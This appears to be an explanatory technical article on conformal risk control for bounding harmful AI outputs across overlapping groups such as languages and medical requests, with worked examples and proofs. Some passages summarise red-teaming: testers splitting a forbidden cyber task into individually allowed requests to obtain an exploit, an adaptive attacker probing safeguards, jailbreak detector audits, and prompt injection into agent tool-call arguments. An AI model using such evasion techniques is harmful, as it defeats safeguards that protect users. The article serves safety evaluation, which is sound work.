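# Distribution-free guarantees on the rate of harmful AI outputs across overlapping groups of users, tasks and languages

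## What is counted, for whom, and what a guarantee promises

Publicly available large language models answer many kinds of request, including English homework, questions in Swahili about drug doses, contracts, code, and occasional attempts to get instructions for a weapon. Some of the answers do harm. Developers usually measure how often this happens as an average over a test set, which can look acceptable even when speakers of one language, or people with one kind of question, fare much worse than the rest. Several methods, of which conformal prediction is the best known, use a sample of labelled past cases to bound the error rate in future ones, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. How well such methods can bound the rate of harmful answers in many overlapping groups simultaneously depends first on what is counted and what "guarantee" means.

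### The harmful-output rate

A harmful output is one that a judge labels harmful. The judge may be a person or another model, and usually works from a written policy. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) leaves the definition of a good or bad answer open. It assumes only a modest set of examples with yes-or-no labels, which human evaluators could produce for whatever criterion the operator prefers.

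The measured rate of harmful outputs depends heavily on the criterion for harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes deliberately conservative grading. In one test, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer. Many such answers discouraged drug use but still counted as failures because they included procedural detail. A laxer judge would have found a lower failure rate in the same transcripts. Judges also disagree with one another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a safety test of two models in ten languages, had human annotators check the judge model's verdicts and used the discrepancy rate as one of its main measures. Conformal guarantees take the labels as given, so they bound the rate of outputs that the judge supplying those labels would call harmful.

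Between the model and the user stands a release gate. It gives each draft output a risk score s between 0 and 1, releases the draft if s is below a threshold λ, and otherwise refuses or passes the request to a person. Write Y = 1 if the judge labels the draft harmful and Y = 0 if not. The harmful-output rate at threshold λ is then

R(λ) = P(s < λ and Y = 1),

the share of all requests in a stated population that end in a released output judged harmful. Refused requests stay in the denominator. Raising λ releases more drafts, so R(λ) can only rise or stay level, and at λ = 0 the gate releases nothing and the rate is zero. Any target is therefore within reach of an operator willing to refuse enough. The hard part is meeting it while still answering most people.

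Published figures often have a different denominator. For instance, a guard's miss rate is the share of harmful responses that it fails to flag. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports results for an output guard, a classifier that does much the same job as the release gate, on 1,709 conversations rendered in each of 17 languages. The guard misses 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. If 5% of drafts were harmful in each language, the harmful-output rates would be 0.23% and 1.11%. But if only 1% of Hindi drafts were harmful, the Hindi rate would be 0.22%, about level with English, even though the guard's miss rate had not changed. Dividing by released outputs alone gives a higher figure. If the gate refuses half of all requests and 1% of all requests end in a harmful answer, then 2% of the answers people receive are harmful.

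Counting output by output can also miss harm that is spread across several outputs, because a judge who sees them one at a time might label each one harmless. Outside testers who attacked Claude Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards reported 11 candidate breaches. According to Anthropic, in 10 of them the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that the company's policy allows individually. In four of those sessions, they obtained a working exploit with help from a weaker second model.

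### How developers report it now

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for cyberdefence. On single prompts that violate the company's usage policy, the model gave a harmless response in 97.84% of cases overall, and the rates for the seven languages tested ranged only from 97.53% in Mandarin Chinese to 98.06% in Hindi. Grouping the same prompts by topic revealed a problem that the language results did not show. On prompts about illegal and controlled substances, the model failed more than 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The language table doesn't separate results by topic, so the failure rate on Korean prompts about illegal drugs, for example, might be higher or lower than the rate for that topic overall.

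The denominator here is a set of test prompts. In February 2026, Anthropic described a baseline set of 6,000 handwritten prompts over 15 topics for testing Claude Opus 4.6. It called these tests "nearly saturated" but still helpful for spotting regressions from one model to the next. That is a sensible use, but estimating the rate of harmful outputs in live traffic requires further assumptions. If one request in a hundred violated the policy and the mix of topics matched the test, Mythos Preview's 2.16% failure rate would come to about 0.02% of all requests. If those violating requests were all about illegal substances, the figure would exceed 0.25%, more than ten times as much.

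The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas in the same seven languages, but for this test Anthropic reports results only for all languages combined. Responses were harmless 94.67% of the time when developers called the model directly without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and 99.53% of the time on the company's consumer site with one. The same model therefore had a failure rate of 5.33% in the first setting and 0.47% in the second. Anthropic measured both rates without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

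Outside benchmarks have a similar form. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chat models by their share of violating responses. Its top grade requires a share below 0.1%, and the lower grades compare a model with a reference system. Version 1.0 of the benchmark covers English only.

There is less evidence about languages with fewer speakers online. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested one open-weight model on the same 75 prompts in six languages. A machine classifier labeled none of the English responses unsafe, but eight of the Swahili responses (10.7%). These counts are compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 4% in English and anywhere from about 5% to 20% in Swahili. The gap between the two languages is probably real for this model and these prompts, but its size is very uncertain.

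Larger samples shrink that kind of uncertainty, but they don't turn a measurement into a guarantee. The margin on Mythos Preview's overall rate is only 0.12 percentage points, yet the test prompts were not drawn from the requests users would send the following month. A guarantee needs a stated relation between the labelled examples and future requests, and a rule for setting the threshold from those examples so that the bound follows from that relation.

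### Groups, and an invented example

A group is any set of requests that the operator can recognise before releasing the answer, such as those in one language, for one task or from one type of user. Detommaso and colleagues write a group as a function g that takes a prompt and its completion and returns 1 for members and 0 for everything else. Membership may depend on the draft answer as well as the request, because the draft exists before the gate acts. It can't depend on the judge's verdict, which the operator doesn't have at that point, so "requests that end in harm" can't be used as a group.

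Groups overlap because requests have several attributes at once. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a question that needs high-school knowledge and is also about mathematics. Anthropic's seven languages and 16 policy areas make 23 groups but 112 pairings of a language with a policy area.

We illustrate the guarantees with an invented assistant that receives 100,000 requests a day. Of these, 2% are in Swahili, 10% are medical, and 0.2% are both. The 0.2% assumes that medical questions are as common in Swahili as in other languages, which may not be true in practice. The operator's target is a harmful-output rate of at most α = 1%. To choose the threshold, the operator has a calibration sample of 10,000 requests for which a judge has labelled every draft, including those the gate would have held back. Without labels on the held-back drafts, the operator could not work out what a higher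 threshold would have let through.

| Requests | Per day | In the calibration sample | Harmful outputs a day at a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Swahili | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Medical | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Swahili and medical | 200 | 20 | 2 |

The 1% is there for easy arithmetic and is no estimate of how any real assistant behaves.

### What "distribution-free" leaves to assume

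*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) assumes that the labelled examples and the new case all come independently from one unknown, arbitrary distribution. A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds whatever that distribution is. The assistant's operator therefore doesn't need to model what people ask, how often drafts are harmful, or how good the risk scores are. Poor scores make the gate refuse more often, but the bound still holds.

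A distribution-free guarantee still needs an assumption about how past and future requests relate. This is usually exchangeability: the calibration examples and the next request are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Suppose you shuffle ten numbered cards and deal nine face up and one face down. If the numbers all differ, the face-down card is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, so the chance that it is higher than all nine visible cards is exactly one in ten. Ties can only reduce that chance. This holds whatever numbers are on the cards. Gibbs and colleagues describe the same argument as the standard proof in conformal prediction: if one sorts the new case's score together with the n calibration scores, it is equally likely to occupy each of the n + 1 places.

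Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Once nine cards are on the table, for example, we know a lot about what the tenth can be, yet the argument still works. It stops working if the dealer can look through the pack and choose which card goes last.

### Two guarantees, and the probability in them

Let λ̂ be the threshold that the operator computes from the calibration sample. A marginal guarantee bounds the rate averaged over all requests:

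P(the next request ends in a released harmful output) ≤ α.

Conformal risk control, a method that sets λ̂ so that the expected loss on the next exchangeable example stays below a target, gives a guarantee of this kind. A group-conditional guarantee makes the same promise separately for each group G on a list:

P(the next request ends in a released harmful output, given that it belongs to G) ≤ α, for every G on the list.

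For the invented assistant, the marginal version allows an average of 1,000 harmful outputs a day, however they are distributed across groups. If all four rows of the table are on the list, the group-conditional version also limits the daily average to 20 for Swahili requests, 100 for medical requests, and 2 for medical requests in Swahili. Detommaso and colleagues argue that marginal promises are too weak for language models in particular, because performance differs so much between tasks. In their example, a model's confidence scores are right on average, but the model is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals.

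Gibbs and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use a finite sample to give an exact guarantee on the rate for each individual request. Guaranteeing the rate for each group on a list is a compromise between that and guaranteeing only a single average.

The probability P in both formulas covers the draw of the calibration sample and the draw of the next request together. Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times: collect 10,000 labelled requests, compute a threshold, receive one new request, and note whether it ends in harm. The guarantee is only that, in the long run, at most 1% of these repetitions end in harm, so a particular threshold can still be too high. Suppose, with exaggerated figures, that 100 companies run the same assistant for the same public and each collects its own calibration sample. Fifty arrive at thresholds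 with a true harmful-output rate of 0.8% and fifty at thresholds with 1.2%. The average is 1%, so the marginal guarantee holds. But each company with the 1.2% rate releases about 1,200 harmful outputs a day until it recalibrates, because every request meets the same threshold. With 10,000 examples and a 1% target, the real spread would be narrower, roughly a tenth of a percentage point either way. A group-conditional guarantee also averages over calibration samples, but it covers only repetitions in which the next request belongs to the group.

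The probability also does not describe any single message. Once the request and the draft are fixed, the label may be fixed too, in which case the chance of harm is 0 or 1.

### Users who adapt

Exchangeability is plausible when people's requests don't depend on how the gate treated earlier ones. An adaptive adversary, by contrast, chooses each request after seeing how the system handled previous ones. Developers already test against such users. For example, Anthropic runs an automated attacker that may call the protected model up to 400 times while attempting a task such as building ransomware. The attacker gets feedback when the safeguards block it, and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try another approach.

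Such an attacker chooses later requests based on the gate's earlier decisions, so those requests are not exchangeable with the calibration sample. A group-conditional guarantee also assumes exchangeability, so it gives no protection against an attacker who writes in Swahili or poses as a doctor. Bounds that hold against such an attacker cannot rely on that assumption. These bounds, called online guarantees, limit the observed frequency of harm over a whole sequence of requests, wherever the requests come from.

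## Bounding the average rate of harmful outputs

When the next request is exchangeable with the calibration sample, an operator can set the threshold by counting harmful drafts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave the general method and its proof. For a release gate, it starts from a loss for each request i:

Lᵢ(λ) = 1 if sᵢ < λ and Yᵢ = 1, and 0 otherwise.

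The expected loss is the harmful-output rate R(λ). Let H(λ) be the number of harmful drafts in the calibration sample that the gate would release at threshold λ. The operator chooses the largest λ for which

(H(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This is the threshold λ̂. The added 1 covers the worst case for the next request, in which its draft is harmful and the gate releases it. If the sample is too small for any λ to qualify, the operator sets λ̂ = 0 and refuses everything.

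For the invented assistant, n = 10,000 and α = 1%. Since 1% of 10,001 is 100.01, H can be at most 99. The operator sorts the harmful drafts from the lowest risk score to the highest and sets the threshold at the 100th score. The gate releases only drafts that score below the threshold, so 99 harmful ones would get through. If the judge labelled 300 of the 10,000 drafts harmful, the gate would hold back the other 201, along with every harmless draft that scores at or above the threshold. The number of harmless drafts held back depends on the quality of the risk score.

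The general method also covers graded losses. The largest possible loss, B, replaces the added 1, so an operator who grades severity from 0 to 3 adds 3.

### Why the bound holds

The proof compares λ̂ with a threshold that the operator can't compute. Imagine that the judge has already labelled the next request's draft too, which makes n + 1 labelled examples. Let λ* be the largest threshold for which

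(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + Lₙ₊₁(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The argument then takes three steps.

1. λ̂ is no higher than λ*. At λ̂, the n calibration losses plus 1 add up to at most α(n + 1). The next request's loss is at most 1, so all n + 1 losses together also add up to at most α(n + 1). That is the condition in the definition of λ*, and λ* is the largest threshold that meets it. (If λ̂ = 0 because nothing qualified, the step is immediate.)
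2. The next request's loss is no greater at λ̂ than at λ*, because lowering a threshold never releases more.
3. The next request's expected loss at λ* is at most α. The value of λ* depends on which n + 1 examples there are, but not on their order. By exchangeability, the next request is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is the average of the n + 1 losses. The definition of λ* caps that average at α.

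Putting the steps together,

P(the next request ends in a released harmful output) = E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(λ*)] ≤ α.

We cannot skip λ* and apply exchangeability directly at λ̂, because the operator fitted λ̂ to the first n examples and not to the last one. In the running example, the harmful-output rate at λ̂ is 0.99% in the calibration sample but slightly higher for the next request. If no two scores tie and harmful drafts are plentiful, the next request ends in harm exactly when its draft is one of the 100 lowest-scoring harmful drafts among all 10,001 drafts. The probability of this is 100/10,001, or about 0.9999%.

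So the bound has almost no slack. The added 1 is necessary because without it the operator would allow 100 harmful releases, and the next request's chance of ending in harm would be 101/10,001, just over the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for independent examples whose losses rarely jump at the same threshold, the method undershoots its target by at most 2B/(n + 1).

### On average, or with 95% confidence

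Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images, where the loss was the fraction of a polyp's pixels that a model missed and the target was 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images, measured the loss on the remaining 781, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. The mean loss was 9.87%, consistent with the theorem, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, though some of that spread comes from measuring on only 781 images.

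If requests are independent, scores don't tie and harmful drafts are plentiful, the release gate's true harmful-output rate at λ̂ varies across calibration samples according to a beta distribution with parameters 100 and 9,901, whatever people ask. The mean rate is 0.9999%, but a particular calibration sample has about a 49% chance of leading to a true rate above 1%, and a 5% chance of leading to one above roughly 1.17%.

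An operator who wants more assurance about the one threshold actually in use can ask for a bound that holds with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration sample. The Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution, provides it. Suppose the true rate at some threshold were 1%. The chance of seeing k or fewer harmful releases among 10,000 requests would be

Σ C(10,000, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k.

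The operator needs the largest k for which the sum is at most 5%. The sum is about 4.6% for k = 83 and 5.7% for k = 84, so k is 83. The threshold moves down from the 100th-lowest harmful score to the 84th.

The operator picks this threshold after looking at the data, which often invalidates a confidence bound. The bound still holds here because the harmful-output rate never falls as λ increases. The chosen threshold is too high only if the gate would release 83 or fewer harmful drafts at the threshold where the true rate reaches 1%, which happens in about 4.6% of samples.

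| Rule | Harmful releases allowed in the sample | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 99 | 1.00% | 49% |
| 95% confidence | 83 | 0.84% | 4.6% |

The extra assurance of a confidence bound requires some additional refusals. It also requires independent draws, whereas conformal risk control needs only exchangeability. The bound can still fail, and *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), an audit of such certificates, sets the permitted share of failures at 10% of repetitions. Which guarantee is better probably depends on how often the operator recalibrates. If the operator draws a fresh sample every week, the errors will roughly average out over a year. But an operator who sets a threshold once and keeps it is relying on a single draw, so the confidence bound seems worth the extra refusals.

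### Harm among all requests, among released outputs and among attacks

Both rules bound harmful outputs as a share of all requests. Suppose a gate receives 1,000 requests and releases 200 answers, 8 of which are harmful. Harmful outputs are then 0.8% of all requests, which meets a 1% target, but 4% of released answers. If 50 of the requests were attacks (deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards) and 6 of the 8 harmful outputs went to attackers, the attack-success rate is 12%.

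In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) recommend bounding the rate of harmful outputs among all requests when there is a fixed budget for total harm. If this rate is at most α, the expected number of harmful outputs in m requests is at most αm. They recommend bounding the rate among released outputs when only low-risk cases should be released. They point out that a system can release a few quite risky cases and still meet a target for the rate among all requests.

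A gate that refuses every request has a harmful-output rate of zero, and one that releases only 1% of requests meets a 1% target even if every answer it releases is harmful. An operator who publishes this rate should therefore also publish the share of requests released. Dividing the rate by that share gives the rate among released outputs, which in the example above is 0.8% divided by 20%, or 4%. The two rates barely differ for a gate that releases 95% of requests, where 1% of all requests becomes 1.05% of released outputs.

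Jailbreaks are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Gao (2026) observes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every jailbreak paper reports an attack-success rate, and that an automated judge supplies the labels. Like the failure rates in system cards, this rate is a share of prompts that testers chose, not of live traffic. Conformal risk control could bound it from a calibration sample of attacks, but only if future attacks were exchangeable with those in the sample.

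Bounding the rate of harm among released outputs is harder because this rate can fall as the threshold rises. If a gate releases 100 answers, 4 of them harmful, and a higher threshold adds 100 harmless ones, the rate drops from 4% to 2%. Step 2 of the proof fails when this can happen. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct non-monotone losses for which their rule's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum.

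In practice the damage may be small. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, splits the original proof into two parts. A loss that moves in only one direction makes the rule stable, in the sense that leaving out one example doesn't increase the average loss. Stability together with exchangeability then gives the bound. For a system that may decline to answer, Angelopoulos measures how unstable the simple rule is, and in the terms of the release gate the result is

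P(released and harmful) ≤ α × P(released) + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

Here K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the sorted list of scores when one of the n + 1 examples is left out. With 10,000 calibration examples and a 1% target, an average K of 5 adds about 0.1 percentage points to the right-hand side. If the gate releases 20% of requests, this adds 0.5 points to the bound on the rate of harm among released outputs, which is half the target. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the scores rank risky cases well.

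Other methods bound this rate without the extra term. Bai and Jin compute a non-negative number for each new request, such that the product of this number and the unknown loss is at most 1 on average. They then use these numbers in a multiple-testing procedure to choose which outputs in a batch to release. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) jointly bounds the risk among accepted outputs and the share accepted, which shows when a system meets its risk target by refusing nearly everything.

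*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a simpler search. It starts at the strictest threshold and tests whether the rate among released outputs is below the target. The search moves to the next threshold after each success and stops at the first failure. The last threshold to succeed has a rate above the target in at most a chosen share of calibration draws, 10% in Kotte's experiments. The experiments measured errors in tasks such as question answering, across 716 configurations of open-weight models, datasets, scores and targets. At targets below 20%, the simplest of three statistical tests certified 51 configurations and the most sensitive certified 80.

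### How many requests a gate must refuse

Kotte accounts for many of the failures with a floor on refusals that no statistical method can get under. Let μ be the average loss if the gate released everything, M the largest loss that one output can cause, and p the share of requests released. If the average loss among released outputs is at most α, those outputs contribute at most αp to μ. The outputs held back contribute at most M(1 − p). So μ ≤ αp + M(1 − p), which rearranges to

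share refused = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

In one of Kotte's examples, a 72-billion-parameter model has an average loss of 24% when it picks out the names of people, places and organisations in text. M is 1 because the model sometimes gets an example completely wrong. An operator must refuse at least 15.6% of inputs (0.14/0.90) to bring the average loss among released outputs down to 10%. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 42%, the operator must refuse at least 35.6%. A better model will lower these minimums, but more calibration data won't.

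For the invented assistant, M = 1 because an output is either harmful or not, and μ = 3% if 300 in 10,000 drafts are harmful. A 1% rate among released outputs then requires refusing at least 2/99, or 2.02%, of requests. A 1% rate among all requests requires holding back harmful drafts on at least 2% of requests, so the minimum is almost the same.

A gate reaches these floors only if every draft it refuses is harmful, so the highest risk scores must all belong to harmful drafts. If the score were unrelated to harm, the assistant could still keep the rate among all requests at 1% by refusing 67% of its drafts, in effect at random. But 3% of the released answers would be harmful however many it refused, so it could guarantee 1% among released outputs only by refusing every request.

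### False alarms and missed harm

A guard model can miss harmful content or raise a false alarm by flagging harmless content. Conformal methods can bound either error, and a "guarantee" in a product description may refer to only one of them.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) bounds the rate of false alarms in email filtering, using a calibration sample of 2,000 legitimate emails. The filter compares each new email's suspicion score with theirs, and flags the email if at most a share α of the 2,001 emails, including the new one, score at least as high. By the same argument as with the shuffled cards, the chance of flagging a legitimate email is at most α. The calibration sample contains no malicious emails, so the method does not guarantee how many of them it will detect, as Bista and colleagues note.

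They compared this threshold with an ordinary one tuned on a validation set, using three language models as scorers and a target of 1% false alarms. The malicious emails in the test were a mix of phishing and spam.

| Scorer | False alarms, tuned threshold | False alarms, conformal | Malicious emails caught, tuned threshold | Malicious emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
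| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal threshold met the false-alarm target with all three scorers, but with GPT-4o it let 43.6% of malicious emails through. If 2% of incoming mail were malicious, the malicious emails that got through would make up about 0.9% of all mail. GPT-4o missed so many partly because it returned only ten distinct scores, which left few thresholds to choose from. Averaging three runs at a non-zero temperature, so that the answers varied, gave 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%.

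The tradeoff looks even worse for jailbreak detectors. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five guard models from five vendors on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from two test sets. At the vendors' default thresholds, the guards rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt, assuming that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable. The range of false alarm rates narrowed to 11–23%, but detection rates on a standard set of jailbreaks fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

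Four of the five guards caught only 10–14% of the attacks, no higher than the rate at which they flagged harmless paraphrases. Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, still caught 42%. Much of the other four's apparent skill therefore seems to have come from flagging many inputs whether or not they were harmful. Their calibrated thresholds would give an operator a valid guarantee for users with innocent questions but very little protection against harm. Bounding the rate of harmful outputs requires labelled harmful drafts in the calibration sample, as in the counting rule above.

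### Two systems that use the rule

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) sends risky requests to a more cautious model or a person instead of refusing them. In its safety experiment, GPT-4.1 scores two ready-made replies to a prompt for helpfulness alone. If one is ahead by a wide enough margin, the system uses it. Otherwise, a "Guardian" chooses between them. Conformal risk control sets the required margin.

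Overman and Bayati used 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which annotators marked which reply was more helpful and graded the severity of each reply's safety violation from 0 to 3. They kept only prompts for which the more helpful reply was the less safe one. The loss was the chosen reply's severity minus that of the safer reply. They calibrated on 500 prompts, tested on another 500, and repeated this 30 times.

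| Target for average excess severity | Measured excess severity | More helpful reply chosen | Sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4.1 alone) | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 47.5% | 19.0% |
| 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% |

The average stayed below the target at every setting. At a target of 0.60, the standard deviation between repetitions was 0.070, so some repetitions probably exceeded the target, which a guarantee on the average allows. Meeting a target of 0.10 on these deliberately difficult prompts meant having the Guardian handle more than nine in ten of them.

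The result is less reassuring than it looks in the table, for two reasons. First, the loss is relative, so choosing the milder of two harmful replies counts as zero loss. Second, the Guardian in this experiment was a rule that used the annotators' severity grades to pick the less severe reply. A real Guardian would have to estimate severity without those grades and would sometimes be wrong.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting rule to agents that operate a phone. An agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some typing, and a trained risk model scores that action from 0 to 1. The system carries out the action if the score is no higher than the threshold. Otherwise, a second model recommends aborting, asking the user to confirm, or reconsidering. The proof in the appendix uses the short cut that skips λ*, but the rule is the same as the gate's and the bound holds.

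With a target of 5% and a held-out pool of 1,075 steps, calibration set the threshold at 0.952. The system executed 89.95% of the proposed actions, and harmful executed actions made up 26 of all steps (2.42%). The counting rule would allow 52 in a calibration sample of that size. Tied scores could explain the gap, since raising the threshold to the next value would let through a whole block of tied actions at once.

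Fixed thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 also kept the harm rate under 5% in this test, so calibration added only a little autonomy. Calibration mattered more when Feng and colleagues removed the component that stops on-screen text from overriding the user's goal. The same fixed thresholds then gave harm rates from 4.84% to 6.51%, while calibration lowered the threshold to 0.378 and gave a rate of 4.19%.

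The guarantee covers only what the gate itself lets through. In a test at the same threshold of 0.952 that included the second model's decisions, the system carried out 93.30% of actions and the harm rate was 5.67%, above the target. If both figures describe the same 1,075 steps, the second stage let through about 36 more actions, about 35 of them harmful. A system that reconsiders its refusals needs a loss that counts harm from actions it later allows, and a threshold calibrated on that loss.

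Feng and colleagues also describe a 1% setting as limiting harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but their loss divides by all proposed actions, including blocked ones. The difference is small here because the system blocks few actions. On their benchmark of 300 phone tasks, harmful executed actions were 2.19% of all steps and 2.44% of executed steps. Feng and colleagues wrote these tasks separately from the calibration data, so the theorem does not cover these measured rates. The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Half the tasks were ordinary errands with no harmful steps. The other half were written to provoke harm, and harmful executed actions were 4.37% of all steps in that half.

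## Why the average says little about one language or task

A gate can meet its target over all requests while failing one group badly, and the smaller the group, the worse the failure can be. Suppose a group G makes up a share p of requests. Let R_G be the harmful-output rate inside it and R_rest the rate among all other requests. The overall rate is

R = p × R_G + (1 − p) × R_rest.

The last term can't be negative, so p × R_G ≤ R. If the overall rate is at most α, then

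R_G ≤ α / p.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) prove this dilution bound in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* and show that it is tight, because a group's rate reaches α/p when all the harm falls inside it. For the invented assistant, a 1% average allows a rate of up to 10% in medical requests or 50% in Swahili requests, since all 1,000 harmful outputs a day could fall among the 2,000 Swahili requests. For medical questions in Swahili, α/p is 500%, so the average sets no limit.

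Real gaps should be smaller than this, if only because a gate can't release more harmful drafts than the model writes, but they can still be large. Suppose that 3% of all drafts are harmful but 9% of Swahili drafts are, and that the risk score works so poorly in Swahili that the gate releases two thirds of the harmful ones. The Swahili rate is then 6%, six times the target. Swahili adds only 0.12 percentage points to the overall average, which is still 1% if the rate in other languages is 0.9%.

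Both assumptions in that example have some support. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that low-resource languages were about three times as likely as high-resource ones to elicit harmful content, even when users had no bad intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that a guard model trained only on English missed translated harmful prompts much more often than English ones.

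Since the early days of the method, conformal predictors have met their overall error target while missing it for particular groups. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019) recounts an example from a 2005 textbook in which the error rate was almost exactly the promised 5% overall but 11.7% on the digit 5. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a more serious case, a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care. The overall risk met its 5% target in all three runs. Alarms without a usable pulse signal, 6% of the total, had a risk of 7.5% (16 of 213 cases) and exceeded the target in two of the three runs. Alarms with every signal present had a risk of 2.9%. The same events recur across runs, so the exact ratio between the two groups' risks is uncertain.

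### Lowering the overall target

An operator could keep a single threshold and lower the target for the overall rate. By the dilution bound, an overall rate of at most αp guarantees a rate of at most α in the group. Rahman and colleagues prove that no higher target gives this guarantee for a controller whose data contain only scores and average losses.

They compare two worlds, and the same argument applies to the release gate. Suppose the operator records each draft's risk score and the judge's label but not the language, and the gate decides from the score alone. In the first world, every Swahili draft is harmless. In the second, all the harmful drafts that the gate releases are in Swahili. The scores and labels are the same in both, so the operator sets the same threshold and gets the same overall rate R. The Swahili rate is zero in the first world and R/p in the second. To guarantee a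 Swahili rate of at most α in the second world, the operator must keep R at or below αp. The same strict threshold then applies in the first world, where it isn't needed to protect Swahili speakers.

The counting rule shows how strict that threshold is with 10,000 calibration examples.

| Group to protect at 1% | Share of requests | Overall target needed | Harmful releases allowed in the whole sample |
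|---|---|---|---|
| None (average only) | 100% | 1% | 99 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Swahili | 2% | 0.02% | 1 |
| Swahili and medical | 0.2% | 0.002% | No threshold qualifies |

The operator could protect Swahili speakers this way by moving the threshold for users of every language from the 100th-lowest harmful score to the second-lowest. The gate would have to refuse everything to give medical questions in Swahili the same protection.

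### A separate threshold for each group

The result assumes that the operator doesn't know which group each request belongs to. A request's language is usually easy to identify, and the simplest fix is then to calibrate each group separately, which is called Mondrian calibration. The operator divides the calibration sample into groups that don't overlap and applies the counting rule separately to each group's n_G examples.

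For example, the gate could use one threshold for Swahili and another for all other languages. The calibration sample has 200 Swahili examples, and 1% of 201 is 2.01, so the Swahili threshold may let through one harmful draft. The threshold for the other languages, based on 9,800 examples, may let through 97. Under the lowered overall target, the gate could release only one harmful draft across all languages.

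The guarantee depends on exchangeability within the group, which follows from exchangeability overall. Suppose some of the shuffled cards have red backs, and the face-down card is one of them. Even if we know which positions hold red-backed cards, those cards are equally likely to be in any order, so the hidden card is equally likely to have any rank among them. Likewise, once we know which requests are in Swahili and that the next one is too, it is equally likely to be any of the 201 Swahili examples. The three-step proof for the average then works with n_G in place of n. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves the corresponding result for prediction sets, and *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) gives the proof for general losses that move in only one direction.

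Aldirawi and Guo also simulated three equally common groups with losses between 0 and 4 and a target of 0.5. With a single threshold, the average loss was 0.497 overall but 1.091 in the hardest group. Separate thresholds brought each group's average loss close to 0.5. On 2,428 graded retinal images with a target of 0.1, the average loss for severe disease was 0.208 with one threshold and 0.036 with separate ones. Aldirawi and Guo treat the retinal result as descriptive because they could not verify how the classifier's training images were chosen.

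Separate thresholds also protect against changes in the mix of users. If every group's rate is at most α, then so is any weighted average of those rates. With a single threshold, the overall rate can exceed α when the mix changes. In the earlier example, where the rate is 6% in Swahili and 0.9% elsewhere, the overall rate would rise from 1% to 1.4% if Swahili grew from 2% to 10% of requests. In experiments with language models, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that a single threshold broke the risk limit for groups in 47% of trials under a moderate change in the mix.

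The drawback of separate calibration is that each threshold depends on fewer examples. With 200 Swahili examples and one permitted harmful release, there is a 5% chance that the true Swahili rate exceeds about 2.35%, compared with 1.17% for the whole sample. Very small groups may get no usable threshold. A medical request in Swahili also has no single threshold unless the operator makes that combination its own group.

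### Groups inside a tool call

Rahman and colleagues applied Mondrian calibration to agents that act through tool calls. In a tool call, the model names an operation, such as sending an email, and fills in its arguments. Each argument has a role, such as a target (a recipient or an account), a credential, a command or ordinary content. An attacker can change an argument against the user's wishes by planting text in a document that the agent reads. Such a change matters far more in the account number of a payment than in the body of an email.

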